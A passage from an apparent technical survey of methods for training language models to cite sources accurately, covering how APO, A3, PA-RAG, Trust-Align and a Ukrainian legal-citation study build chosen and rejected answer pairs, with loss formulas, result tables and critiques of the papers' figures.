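|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant but supported | Tacoma lies on Puget Sound. | One about the city | Matches its source but doesn't answer the question |
| Fabrication | The bridge collapsed because its builders had used cheap steel. | 1 and 2 | Neither passage mentions steel |
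| Mistaken synthesis | The bridge collapsed on 1 July 1940. | 1 and 2 | Joins the date in passage 1 to the event in passage 2 |
| Omission | The bridge opened on 1 July 1940. | 1 and 2 | Leaves out the collapse |

For the last three types, the model receives the good sentence in its prompt and must write a worse one. For fabrication, it must ignore the evidence but stay on topic. For mistaken synthesis, it must identify the entities and relationships in the evidence and then mix them up. The omission prompt contains no passages but includes two worked examples, one of which is a list of ingredients for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich that leaves out the jelly.

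Li and colleagues classify omission as a failure of support, but passage 1 fully supports the omission sentence in the table, so that sentence would have a citation recall of 1. Omission pairs therefore mainly teach the model to write complete answers rather than to cite better.

The irrelevant pairs have a different problem, which is that their source passages may be missing from the input. The algorithm stores each pair with the original five passages, which may not include the irrelevant ones. If they are missing and the training code doesn't add them, the rejected sentence is unsupported as well as irrelevant, which is the easy kind of error that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

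### How the pairs turned out

| Kind of sentence | Number | Average citations | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 95,623 | 1.77 | 174 |
| Irrelevant but supported | 69,825 | 1.98 | 148 |
| Fabrication | 31,600 | 1.77 | 110 |
| Mistaken synthesis | 42,821 | 1.78 | 212 |
| Omission | 21,202 | 1.78 | 94 |

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that the pipeline produced 95,263 pairs, but the three unsupported types in their appendix add up to 95,623, so the abstract probably has two digits swapped. Both figures leave out the irrelevant sentences. If each of those also forms a pair, as the algorithm specifies, the total is about 165,000. Li and colleagues gave the three unsupported types equal weight to balance them, but the data contains twice as many synthesis errors as omissions.

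The chosen sentences and the three unsupported types have almost the same number of citations, so in most of these pairs, both sentences probably have the same citations and differ only in wording. Such pairs teach the model to write sentences that fit their citations. This can raise citation scores, but it gives the model less direct practice at choosing between passages.

A model could learn to rank many of these pairs correctly just by preferring the longer sentence, because the average omission is about half as long as the average chosen sentence and the average fabrication is less than two-thirds as long. The synthesis errors partly offset this because they are longer than the chosen sentences.

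### A loss for single statements

Ordinary DPO compares whole answers. A language model writes one statement after another, so the probability of an answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}),$$

where $s_{<i}$ is the text before statement $i$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an answer's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its statements. Write $\rho_i^w$ and $\rho_i^l$ for the log-ratios of statement $i$ in the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers have $n$ statements, the DPO loss for the pair becomes

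$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\rho_i^w - \rho_i^l\big]\Big).$$

The derivation in Li and colleagues' paper adds statement probabilities where it should multiply them. Its next line rewrites a logarithm as a sum of logarithms, which is valid for a product but not for a sum. The error doesn't affect the final formula.

In the whole-answer loss, a large margin on one statement can offset a negative margin on another. Suppose that, after multiplying by $\beta$, the margin is 3 for the first pair of statements, which the model ranks correctly, and −1 for the second, which it ranks wrongly. The total margin is 2, so the loss is only 0.13, and both pairs get the same small gradient weight, $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$.

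APO instead treats each pair of statements as a separate example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{statement}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_i^w - \rho_i^l]\big).$$

The average is over all pairs of statements. The first statement's weight is now $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$ and the second's is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so training concentrates on the statement the model still gets wrong.

Li and colleagues leave $-\log \sigma$ out of their version of the formula, so it is unclear whether it applies to each statement's margin separately or once to the average margin. Averaging first would give ordinary DPO with $\beta$ divided by the number of statements, and good statements could still offset bad ones. Applying $-\log \sigma$ separately fits the data better, since each pair consists of two alternatives for the same sentence.

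### Replaying the curated data

Every synthetic pair has a fixed winner, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it already is. The model can therefore overfit to the pairs and drift away from natural writing. To counter this, Li and colleagues use experience replay, adding the imitation loss on first-stage examples at regular intervals during the preference stage. This loss directly raises the probability of complete, cited answers, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

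They give neither the interval nor results without replay, so the effect of replay is unknown. They also limited drift by making only one pass over the pairs and by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

### Results

Li and colleagues compared APO with several earlier methods, mostly using published scores. These included Self-RAG and few-shot prompting, which gives the model a few examples of cited answers but no training. Another method, AGREE, trains on automatically collected data and revisits unsupported statements at answer time.

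| Method | ASQA: facts | ASQA: F1 | StrategyQA: accuracy | StrategyQA: F1 | ELI5: claims | ELI5: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 35.2 | 38.9 | 65.5 | 25.4 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Self-RAG | 31.7 | 70.8 | 62.1 | 33.8 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| AGREE | 39.4 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 18.4 |
| APO, curated stage only | 36.6 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| APO, both stages | 40.5 | 71.2 | 61.8 | 39.6 | 13.5 | 25.2 |

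The preference stage raised citation F1 by 7.7 points on ASQA, 9.2 on StrategyQA and 7.0 on ELI5. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds on ASQA and ELI5, recall and precision varied by about 0.2 points or less, so chance in training doesn't explain the gains. The TRUE entailment model scored the citations but wasn't used to make the preference pairs, so the gains don't simply reflect training on the scoring model's own judgments.

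APO beat the best earlier method, Self-RAG, by only 0.4 points of F1 on ASQA, though APO's answers contained many more of the required facts. Asai and colleagues report a precision of 70.3 and a recall of 71.3 for Self-RAG. Li and colleagues swap these two figures, which doesn't affect F1 but exaggerates Self-RAG's small lead in precision over APO, which scored 69.6.

APO's accuracy on StrategyQA was 61.8%, the lowest of any method tested, although Li and colleagues also write that APO outperformed the other methods in correctness on all three datasets. It answered about 18 fewer of the 490 questions correctly than few-shot prompting did. The preference stage slightly reduced accuracy on StrategyQA, and it lowered fluency on ASQA from 77.7 to 73.2.

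Some of the gain in citation scores may come from a rule that Li and colleagues apply to the model's finished answer. The rule gives each uncited statement the citations of the next cited one. An uncited statement has a recall of 0, so this can only help recall. Li and colleagues don't report scores without the rule, or whether they also applied it to the model that had only the curated stage of training. The rule ignores which sources the model used, so the added citations are not evidence of faithfulness.

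APO's advantage on ASQA disappeared when the models received short extracts instead of full passages. Li and colleagues compared APO with the chat version of Llama-2-13B, which they only prompted. With the usual five passages, APO's citation F1 was 71.2 and the chat model's was 55.8. With ten short extracts, APO scored 54.5 and the chat model 54.6. On ELI5, APO did better with extracts than with full passages, scoring 36.1 against the chat model's 29.0.

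### Which parts of the pipeline helped

Li and colleagues retrained the model on ASQA with parts of the data or method changed:

| Version | Facts | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.5 | 71.2 |
| Without fabrication pairs | 40.4 | 67.3 |
| Without synthesis pairs | 40.2 | 71.2 |
| Without omission pairs | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| Without ASQA questions | 38.8 | 69.4 |
| Whole-answer pairs | 38.9 | 67.1 |
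| Curated stage only | 36.6 | 63.5 |

Fabrication pairs mattered most for citations. Removing them lowered the citation score by 3.9 points, about half of the preference stage's gain. Omission pairs had a small effect, larger on facts than on citations, as one would expect if they mainly train the model to be complete.

Removing the synthesis pairs left citation F1 unchanged, although they were the largest of the three unsupported types. Li and colleagues say human evaluation showed a benefit, but that evaluation only sorted the errors of the finished model. It did not include a model trained without synthesis pairs, so it can't show what those pairs contributed. Citation F1 may not have changed because the errors written for these pairs were too clumsy for the model to learn from, or because ASQA questions rarely require combining sources.

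Applying preference optimization to single statements instead of whole answers added 4.1 points, more than any one type of error did. Li and colleagues don't describe how they built the whole-answer pairs, so the gain may reflect differences in the data as well as in the loss.

ASQA questions made up less than a tenth of the preference questions, yet removing them lowered the score by 1.8 points. They came from ASQA's training set, and Li and colleagues checked that none appeared in the test. The other questions produced most of the gain, but the drop suggests that developers should include questions like those their users will ask.

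The curated stage was essential. Training on the pairs alone gave a recall of 50.6 and a precision of 38.0, for an F1 of about 43. The curated stage alone scored 20 points higher. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of the irrelevant pairs, so it is unknown whether the most common type of rejected sentence helps.

### Changing the loss

Li and colleagues also trained on their data with three alternatives to DPO, which differ mainly in when they stop pushing the answers apart.

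IPO (identity preference optimisation) was designed for the overfitting problem that replay addresses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO loses a source of regularisation by removing the reward model. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

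With $\beta = 0.1$, the target difference is 5. The log-ratios in the earlier DPO example were +2 and −3, which differ by exactly 5, so the IPO loss would be 0 and training on that pair would stop. The DPO loss was still 0.474, so DPO would keep increasing the difference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair. This restrains learning on easy pairs, but it also gives a slight omission and a blatant fabrication the same target.

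SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted to human preferences, combines a margin with imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\!\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\delta = 1$, so the first term is zero once the chosen answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term trains the model to imitate a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this term, which works much like APO's replay. SLiC compares probabilities directly, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model as a reference.

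KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Each answer has only a label, desirable or undesirable. In *SLIME* (2026), the loss for one answer is

$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

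The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point on average, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable answers. In tests on general chat data, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. For citations, a critic's yes-or-no labels are already in the form KTO needs, so a developer could train on the model's own labelled statements without writing alternatives. Li and colleagues tested KTO only on the data they had made for pairs.

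| Method | ASQA: facts | ASQA: F1 | ELI5: claims | ELI5: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-level DPO | 40.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 25.2 |
| IPO | 39.9 | 70.9 | 13.5 | 25.6 |
| SLiC | 40.1 | 70.8 | 13.7 | 25.6 |
| KTO | 39.8 | 70.5 | 14.3 | 25.6 |
| Imitating chosen sentences | 29.0 | 61.4 | 10.6 | 32.5 |

The F1 scores of the four preference methods differ by at most 0.7 points on ASQA and 0.4 on ELI5, with DPO slightly ahead on one dataset and slightly behind on the other. On this data, the choice of loss made far less difference than removing the fabrication pairs, which fits Song's argument that data matters more than the training algorithm.

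### The exception on ELI5

The last row of the table contradicts Li and colleagues' summary that every preference method improved on both the curated stage and simple imitation. On ELI5, imitation had the highest citation F1 by about seven points. The March 2024 preprint and the version published at the ACL conference that August contain the same figures and summary. A typing error in one cell is unlikely, since the recall of 34.5 and precision of 30.8 give an F1 of 32.5.

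The imitating model's answers covered fewer of the reference claims, 10.6% against 13.5% for the full method. On ASQA, the share of required facts in its answers also fell, from 36.6% after the curated stage to 29.0%. The model may have learned to write shorter or safer answers that stay close to the passages, which makes them easier to support but less informative. Li and colleagues don't report the length of its answers, so this explanation is a guess.

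A developer who cares only about citation F1 would choose imitation for ELI5, but the choice is harder for one who also wants complete answers. On ASQA, imitation was worse on both measures, so the ELI5 result doesn't show that it is generally better. Zhao and colleagues also found a large advantage for pairs when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. An automatic judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 51.7% of the time after further imitation of preferred summaries, and 82.9% of the time after SLiC on the pairs. However, the SLiC summaries were about a third longer, which may have raised their win rate.

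### The errors that remained

Li and colleagues collected 50 of the trained model's outputs on ASQA that TRUE had marked as containing errors, and sorted the errors by hand:

- Fabrication accounted for 48.4%.
- Misattribution, in which the cited source doesn't support the statement, accounted for 26.4%.
- Omission accounted for 18.7%.
- Mistaken synthesis accounted for 6.5%.

Shares of 50 outputs would be multiples of 2%, so these percentages must be shares of individual errors, whose total Li and colleagues don't give. The percentages describe the kinds of errors but don't measure how common failures are. Without the same count for the model before the preference stage, they also can't show which errors the training reduced. Li and colleagues used TRUE to select the sample, so it leaves out any outputs whose errors TRUE missed.

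Some of the fabrications occurred because a passage was cut off. In one case, a passage about the Rams, an American football team, ended mid-sentence just before naming the opponent in their first home game in St. Louis. The model named the Chicago Bears, who appeared in none of the passages. Cutting sources into 100-word passages makes such cutoffs common, so dropping incomplete sentences from the input might prevent some fabrications without any training.

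The categories also overlap. One answer about the Thirteenth Amendment stated that Lincoln signed the resolution on 1 February 1865, after Congress had passed it on 7 February. Li and colleagues classed this as an omission because the answer used passage 4 without citing it. But the answer also contains a synthesis error, the impossible order of events. According to passage 5, the resolution Congress passed on 7 February was a different one, which declared the president's signature unnecessary. If each output gets only one label, the low figure for synthesis errors may be an undercount.

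Li and colleagues acknowledge that their three question-answering datasets may not represent real use, and that their synthetic errors may not cover every kind of error a model can make. They also did not test whether the method remains affordable with larger datasets, or how well it works with poor sources. They trained only one 13-billion-parameter model, which cited poorly to begin with, so its gains are a poor guide to how much the same data would improve a stronger model.

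## Making rejected answers by damaging correct ones

APO used a language model to write each bad sentence but didn't check that the sentence was bad. A short program can make pairs with less computation. It can change a passage number in an answer with good citations to make the rejected answer, or correct a model's wrong citation to make the chosen one. Either way, the two answers differ only in their citations, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by length or style, as it partly could with APO's data.

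Both approaches need a reliable way to tell good citations from bad ones. The errors also have to resemble the ones that models make, which is harder to achieve.

### A3: starting from answers that are easy to cite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, made all of their training data without human labels. (They are not the team that compared chunk lengths.) GPT-4 makes too many citation mistakes for its answers to serve directly as examples, so they gave it easier jobs and left the rest to programs:

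1. They start from WikiGraphs, a dataset that records how the subjects of Wikipedia articles relate to one another. For a given subject, they gather passages about related subjects and keep those that mention more than two of them. Half of the 31,823 sets contain a single passage and half contain several.
2. For a single passage, GPT-4 writes a short summary, which becomes the answer, and then a question that the summary answers. For several passages, it writes a question and a cited answer that connect them.
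3. An entailment model scores the citations, and a program discards answers with a low citation F1.
4. A program adds irrelevant passages, shuffles the list and renumbers the citations to match.

When GPT-4 answered existing search questions from retrieved passages, the model trained on its answers had a citation recall of 62.6 and a precision of 55.2 on ASQA. When GPT-4 instead wrote new questions to fit the passages, recall rose to 73.0 and precision fell to 51.9. Using linked passages instead of retrieved ones then raised precision to 72.7. Wang and colleagues also tried combining passages at random, but GPT-4's answers then usually cited only one of them, and such answers don't train a model to combine sources.

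### What the filter removes

The filter keeps an answer only if its citation F1 is at least 0.9, which effectively requires a perfect score for short answers. If an answer has five statements and five citations, one irrelevant citation lowers precision to 0.8 and F1 to 0.89, so the answer fails.

Only 13,225 of the 31,823 Wikipedia examples passed, or 42%. Wang and colleagues repeated the process with scientific papers from arXiv, pairing papers that were each other's closest match and using a different model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, as the writer. Only 1,275 of those 19,924 examples passed, or 6%. They don't explain why the pass rate was lower. Doubao may have been a weaker writer, or the entailment model may have been less accurate on technical language. The entailment model, TRUE, had rejected many supported claims in Malaviya and colleagues' test, so the filter probably discarded many good examples.

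In tests on Llama-2-7B, discarding them still worked better than leaving the data unfiltered, but only with a high threshold. Filtering also reduced irrelevant citations in the trained model's answers much more than adding irrelevant passages did.

Three undergraduates checked 100 random samples of the surviving data and judged 84% relevant to the question and 78% "supportive", meaning the evidence was enough to verify the answer. By comparison, 73% of HAGRID's checked answers were fully supported without such a filter. If 22% of the 13,225 Wikipedia examples lack sufficient evidence, the model imitates about 2,900 flawed answers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the check as confirmation that the data is of high quality.

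Noise passages, the irrelevant passages that HAGRID lacked, shouldn't be too close to the topic. Citation F1 on ASQA was about 81 when the noise came from a different scientific field or the same broad field, but 77 when it came from the same narrow subfield. A closely related paper may also support the answer, in which case training lowers the probability of a correct citation. Researchers who train search engines face the same trade-off. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a model learns little from random wrong results because it quickly learns to reject them, while a search for harder ones often turns up correct results that nobody had labelled.

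### Four kinds of damage

Wang and colleagues use the filtered answers first as examples to imitate and then as the chosen answer in each preference pair. To make the rejected answer, they add random citations, remove correct ones, replace correct ones with random ones, or have a language model answer the question from irrelevant passages alone.

Ways of damaging a correct answer differ greatly in how much they lower the citation score. Suppose someone asks how long the Tacoma Narrows Bridge stood, and the chosen answer is "It stood for about four months", citing passages 1 and 2 for the dates it opened and collapsed. Passage 4, which describes the narrow deck, can serve as the irrelevant passage.

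| Damage | Rejected answer | Passages cited | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a citation | It stood for about four months. | 1, 2 and 4 | 0.8 |
| Remove a citation | It stood for about four months. | 1 | 0 |
| Change a citation | It stood for about four months. | 1 and 4 | 0 |
| Answer from an irrelevant passage | The bridge had a narrow deck. | 4 | 1 |

The last rejected answer has a perfect citation score. Like APO's "irrelevant but supported" sentences, it trains the model to answer the question rather than to cite accurately.

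Damaging an answer also doesn't always make it worse. If two passages each give the full answer, ALCE's rules accept citations to both, and removing one leaves an answer that still scores 1 but is labelled as rejected. If the chosen answer has an unnecessary citation that the filter missed, removing it makes the rejected answer better than the chosen one. Scoring the damaged answers and keeping only those whose F1 had fallen would catch both problems, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing this.

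The paper's printed example raises a similar doubt. The question is when the Battle of Rennell Island took place and why it mattered in the Guadalcanal campaign of the Second World War. Passage 1 gives the date, 29–30 January 1943. Passage 2 describes the battle as the campaign's last major engagement between the American and Japanese navies. The paper omits the text of passage 3. Passages 4 and 5, about a goalball player and London rugby teams, are noise. The chosen answer states the date and the significance in one sentence and cites passages 1, 2 and 3. The rejected answer has the same wording but cites passage 5, apparently in place of passage 2.

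The chosen answer probably has one citation too many. Passages 1 and 2 appear to cover the whole sentence. If it needs nothing from passage 3, at most two of the three citations are correct, so F1 is no higher than 0.8 and the filter should have removed the example. The imitation stage trains the model to reproduce the extra citation, and the preference stage does little to correct it because both answers cite passage 3.

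### What A3's training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained several models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with GPT-4 for comparison:

| Model and training | ASQA: facts | ASQA: recall | ASQA: precision | ELI5: claims | ELI5: recall | ELI5: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 27.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama, imitating HAGRID | 28.6 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 6.9 | 17.6 | 19.3 |
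| Llama, imitating A3 | 31.3 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 7.6 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama, A3 with pairs | 32.5 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 7.4 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 41.3 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 53.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. On ASQA, the damaged answers added only about three points of recall and precision. On ELI5, where the model had much more room to improve, they added eight points of recall and nearly 12 of precision. Adding the 1,275 arXiv examples raised the final recall slightly, to 84.1 on ASQA and 50.3 on ELI5.

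The trained model cited better than GPT-4 on ASQA and about as well on ELI5, but its ELI5 answers contained only about half as many of the reference claims. For another small model, Mistral-7B, the preference stage raised citation recall on ELI5 from 37.6 to 60.7, while the share of reference claims fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. Some of the improvement in citations may therefore come from including less information in the answers.

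On Llama-2-7B, the gains from more data flattened at about 5,000 imitation examples and 9,000 preference pairs. A program can make as many damaged answers as a developer wants, but after the first few thousand, they probably teach the model the same few things again. Wang and colleagues didn't test the four kinds of damage separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

### PA-RAG: correcting the model's own mistakes

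Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *PA-RAG*, worked in the opposite direction. They let the model make its own citation errors and wrote a program to correct them. The program goes through an answer one statement at a time:

1. It asks TRUE whether the cited passages support the statement.
2. If they don't, it tries other combinations of the supplied passages until it finds one that does. With five passages there are only 31 combinations.
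3. It removes any citation that the statement doesn't need.

Each correction produces a preference pair whose outputs contain only the citation. The input contains the question, the passages and the model's answer up to the wrong citation. The chosen output is the corrected citation, and the rejected output is the original one. For example, if the model attributes the bridge's wind speed to passages 3 and 4 but only passage 3 supports it, the chosen output is "3".

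The rejected citations had an average recall of about 27%, so roughly a quarter of them supported their statement and must have been wrong only because they cited too much. The rest lacked support. This mixture comes from the model's real behaviour, whereas the mixture in A3 was a design choice.

Wu and colleagues trained the model in four stages. The model first imitated 58,858 answers written by GPT-3.5, with citations corrected by the same program. It then learned from 11,788 pairs to use all the relevant passages, from 13,399 pairs to ignore noise, and from 22,525 pairs to cite correctly. In the first set, the rejected answers were incomplete because the program had hidden some of the relevant passages from the model. In the second set, they were incomplete answers the model gave when noise surrounded the relevant passages.

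The order of the first two preference stages mattered. After imitation training, Llama-2-7B's answers contained 38.0% of the required facts on ASQA. Learning to use passages and then to ignore noise raised that share to 46.4%. Training on noise alone lowered it to 25.9%, and mixing the two sets gave 33.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that can't yet recognise useful passages learns to ignore passages in general. They always put the citation stage last, so they don't show whether its position matters.

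The citation stage raised citation F1 in every test. The table shows the scores before and after this stage. WebQuestions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are collections of factual questions. The training data drew on the first two but not on TriviaQA.

| Model | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.4 → 77.2 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 73.3 → 76.5 | 66.9 → 70.4 |
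| Llama-2-13B | 76.6 → 79.2 | 78.8 → 79.6 | 75.5 → 77.3 | 67.7 → 70.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.8 → 80.9 | 80.5 → 82.0 | 79.0 → 80.2 | 71.5 → 72.5 |

The average gain was 3.2 points for Llama-2-7B, 2.0 for Llama-2-13B and 1.7 for Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-7B gained the most, and it was the only model learning from its own mistakes, since all the errors in the pairs came from it. The other two also started from higher scores, which left them less room to improve. As with A3, imitation had already produced the largest gain, raising Llama-2-7B from 25.7 to 72.8 on ASQA.

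TRUE both selected the corrections and scored the final answers, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with TRUE's mistakes. A3 has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tried another entailment model as the filter and got almost the same scores from TRUE, which is mildly reassuring. But the number of examples changed by only 290, so they may have refiltered only the arXiv data.

PA-RAG's corrections also don't show that the citations are faithful. The program looks for a passage that supports a sentence the model has already written, without information about which passage the model used. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, it post-rationalises the citation.

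### Trust-Align: learning when not to answer

A3 writes its questions from the passages, so the passages always contain the answer. Real searches often don't return it. A model that has learned to answer every question with citations may then answer from memory and cite whichever passage looks closest.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) included such cases in Trust-Align, the method they present in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. They took about 10,000 questions from ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, ALCE's dataset of questions with lists as answers. They paired these questions with different combinations of relevant and irrelevant passages to make about 70,000 inputs. If the passages support at least one of the known correct claims, GPT-4 writes the chosen answer by joining the supported claims together, and a program then cites the smallest set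 of passages it can find that covers them. If the passages support none, the chosen answer is a refusal.

The rejected answers are real mistakes. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the source datasets, ran it on all the inputs, and found errors in 40,985 of its answers, or 59%. They sorted these into five types, and one answer can have several:

| Error | Answers | Severity $e_i$ | Weight $w_i$ |
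|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses although the passages contain an answer | 8,786 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Answers although they don't | 13,067 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cites irrelevant passages | 12,656 | 1 − citation precision | 0.34 |
| Cites passages that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 1 − citation recall | 0.26 |
| Misses correct claims | 14,783 | 1 − answer score | 0.40 |

An answer's total severity is $\sum_i w_i e_i$. If its citation precision, citation recall and answer score are all 0.5, the total is $0.5 \times (0.34 + 0.26 + 0.40) = 0.50$, the same as for an unjustified refusal. Song and colleagues kept the worst half of the faulty answers, which left about 19,000 pairs for DPO.

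On Llama-3-8B, Trust-Align reached a citation F1 of 88.3 on ASQA, against 66.1 for the distillation method FRONT. On ELI5 the scores were 50.2 and 44.7. But these scores cover only the questions each model answered, and good citation is easier for a model that skips difficult questions. FRONT answered nearly all the questions. Trust-Align answered 56% on ASQA, where the passages contained an answer to 64% of the questions, and 15.5% on ELI5, where they contained an answer to 21%.

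When Song and colleagues removed the refusal examples, the model answered every ASQA question, which makes the comparison with FRONT fairer. Its citation F1 was 81.4, still 15 points above FRONT's, so about two-thirds of the original gap doesn't depend on refusing.

DPO also made the model more cautious than imitation did. Imitating only the chosen answers gave a citation F1 of 81.0 on ASQA, with 69% of questions answered. DPO raised the F1 to 88.3 but lowered the share answered to 56% and made the model slightly worse at judging when to refuse. On ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data, the DPO model matched GPT-4's citation F1 of about 70 but answered only 16% of the questions, compared with 72% for GPT-4.

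Better citation is difficult to attribute to the citation errors in particular. For Llama-2-7B, leaving answers with these errors out of the training data lowered citation F1 on ELI5 from 48.4 to 42.8. Leaving out the answers that missed correct claims lowered it more, to 38.3.

### Corrupting citations to Ukrainian law

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, tested random damage on citations of a different kind, those to articles of a legal code, such as article 625 of the Civil Code. A model that cites articles from memory can invent them. Ovcharov used a graph that links Ukrainian court decisions to the articles they cite. The chosen text contains the citations from a real decision, and a program corrupts one of them to make the rejected text. The program substitutes another article of the same code, switches to a different code, or invents an article number between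 9000 and 9999.

This produced 2,244 pairs from decisions made in 2024. After DPO, the small model Qwen2.5-3B ranked 99.7% of the validation pairs correctly, averaged over three runs. It had passed 95% after 30 of the 339 training steps.

Ovcharov warns against reading much into this result. Both texts in a pair come from the same template, and no Ukrainian code has articles numbered in the 9000s, so a model can reject about a quarter of the corrupted citations by the length of the number. In about half of the pairs, the name of the code doesn't fit the surrounding text. Spotting either fault doesn't require knowledge of which law applies to the case. Ovcharov never tested whether the model cited better in text it generated, and withdrew an earlier claim that the graph could substitute for human oversight.

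The graph was also unreliable for checking citations, because the resulting scores mostly measured how much of the law it covered. Ovcharov collected 400 answers to legal questions from four commercial models and counted how many of the cited articles appeared in the graph. With an early version containing about 467,000 citation records, the models' average scores ranged from 79% to 86%, so they seemed to be inventing many citations. Ten weeks later the graph had grown to 331 million records, and the same answers scored between 98.9% and 99.9%. Ovcharov had also checked 54 citations that were missing from the smaller graph, all from a fifth system excluded from the comparison, and found that all 54 were real.

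Using the smaller graph to label training pairs would have taught the model to avoid real but rarely cited laws. Even a complete graph shows only that an article exists, not that it supports the statement.

### Whether artificial errors are too easy

In the legal experiment, the damage was so obvious that the average margin between chosen and rejected texts was 25.9 by the end of training. A pair with that margin has a DPO gradient weight of about $6 \times 10^{-12}$, so the model learns practically nothing more from it. A3's rugby passage is also an obvious error, because a model that wrongly cites a source for the Battle of Rennell Island is much more likely to pick another passage about the Pacific war than one about rugby.

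Evidence from other tasks suggests that models learn more from harder errors, up to a point. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a model learned to fill gaps in computer code from preference pairs with artificial mistakes. It completed 32.7% of the test cases exactly after training on easy mistakes, 37.4% after medium ones and 37.7% after hard ones. *SeaPO* (2025) reports that inserting errors into rejected answers generally helped, but that answers with almost nothing right brought negligible improvement.

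*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found contrary evidence on general chat data, where pairs with a large difference in quality trained a better model than pairs with a small one. However, a language model had rated those answers, and when two ratings are close, the label is more likely to be wrong. A damaged citation can be hard to spot and still be labeled reliably, provided that someone has checked that the new passage doesn't support the statement. The result is therefore a weaker objection to using hard citation errors than it first appears.

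For citations, the existing results don't show that real errors work better than artificial ones. On ASQA, training with A3's damaged answers raised the citation F1 of Llama-3.1-8B by 3.0 points, from 79.9. Training with PA-RAG's corrected errors raised the citation F1 of Llama-3-8B, a similar model, by 3.2 points, from 77.8. This comparison is only rough, because the two projects differed in their data, their earlier training and the kinds of answers they rejected. None of these teams ran a proper test, which would keep the model, questions and chosen answers the same and change only where the rejected citations came from.

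Until someone does, developers can at least make the damage less obvious by replacing a correct citation with another passage that the search returned for the same question, after checking that it doesn't support the statement. For legal citations, Ovcharov suggests swapping in a neighbouring article from the same chapter or one that had been repealed by the date of the decision. Developers should also add citations about as often as they remove them, since a model that sees only additions or only removals can rank every pair correctly by counting citations.

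## Ranking the model's own answers

A developer can also get preference pairs without writing or damaging any answers. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and the developer pairs a high-scoring answer, labeled as chosen, with a low-scoring one, labeled as rejected. The answers differ because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, and some cite better than others. In a simpler version, called rejection sampling, the developer keeps only the best answers and trains the model to imitate them.

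PA-RAG and Trust-Align already used real mistakes as rejected answers, but a program or GPT-4 supplied the chosen ones. Here the model writes both.

### Why the model's own answers are useful

A model learns most from a rejected answer that it might have written itself, and it would be unlikely to write A3's rugby citation. On general chat data, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared models' own answers to 2,000 prompts with answers from other sources. Every starting model tended to give its own answers a higher probability, so pairs built from its own answers cover mistakes it is likely to make.

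Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on toy problems and chat data in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Methods that sample from the model in training, or that lower the probability of bad answers, generally beat methods that only imitate good ones, and combining the two helps more than either alone. These methods help most when the model rarely writes the best answers. If it already writes them often, imitation can be enough. A small model that seldom cites correctly therefore has more to gain from preference pairs than a strong one, provided it sometimes produces a good answer to choose.

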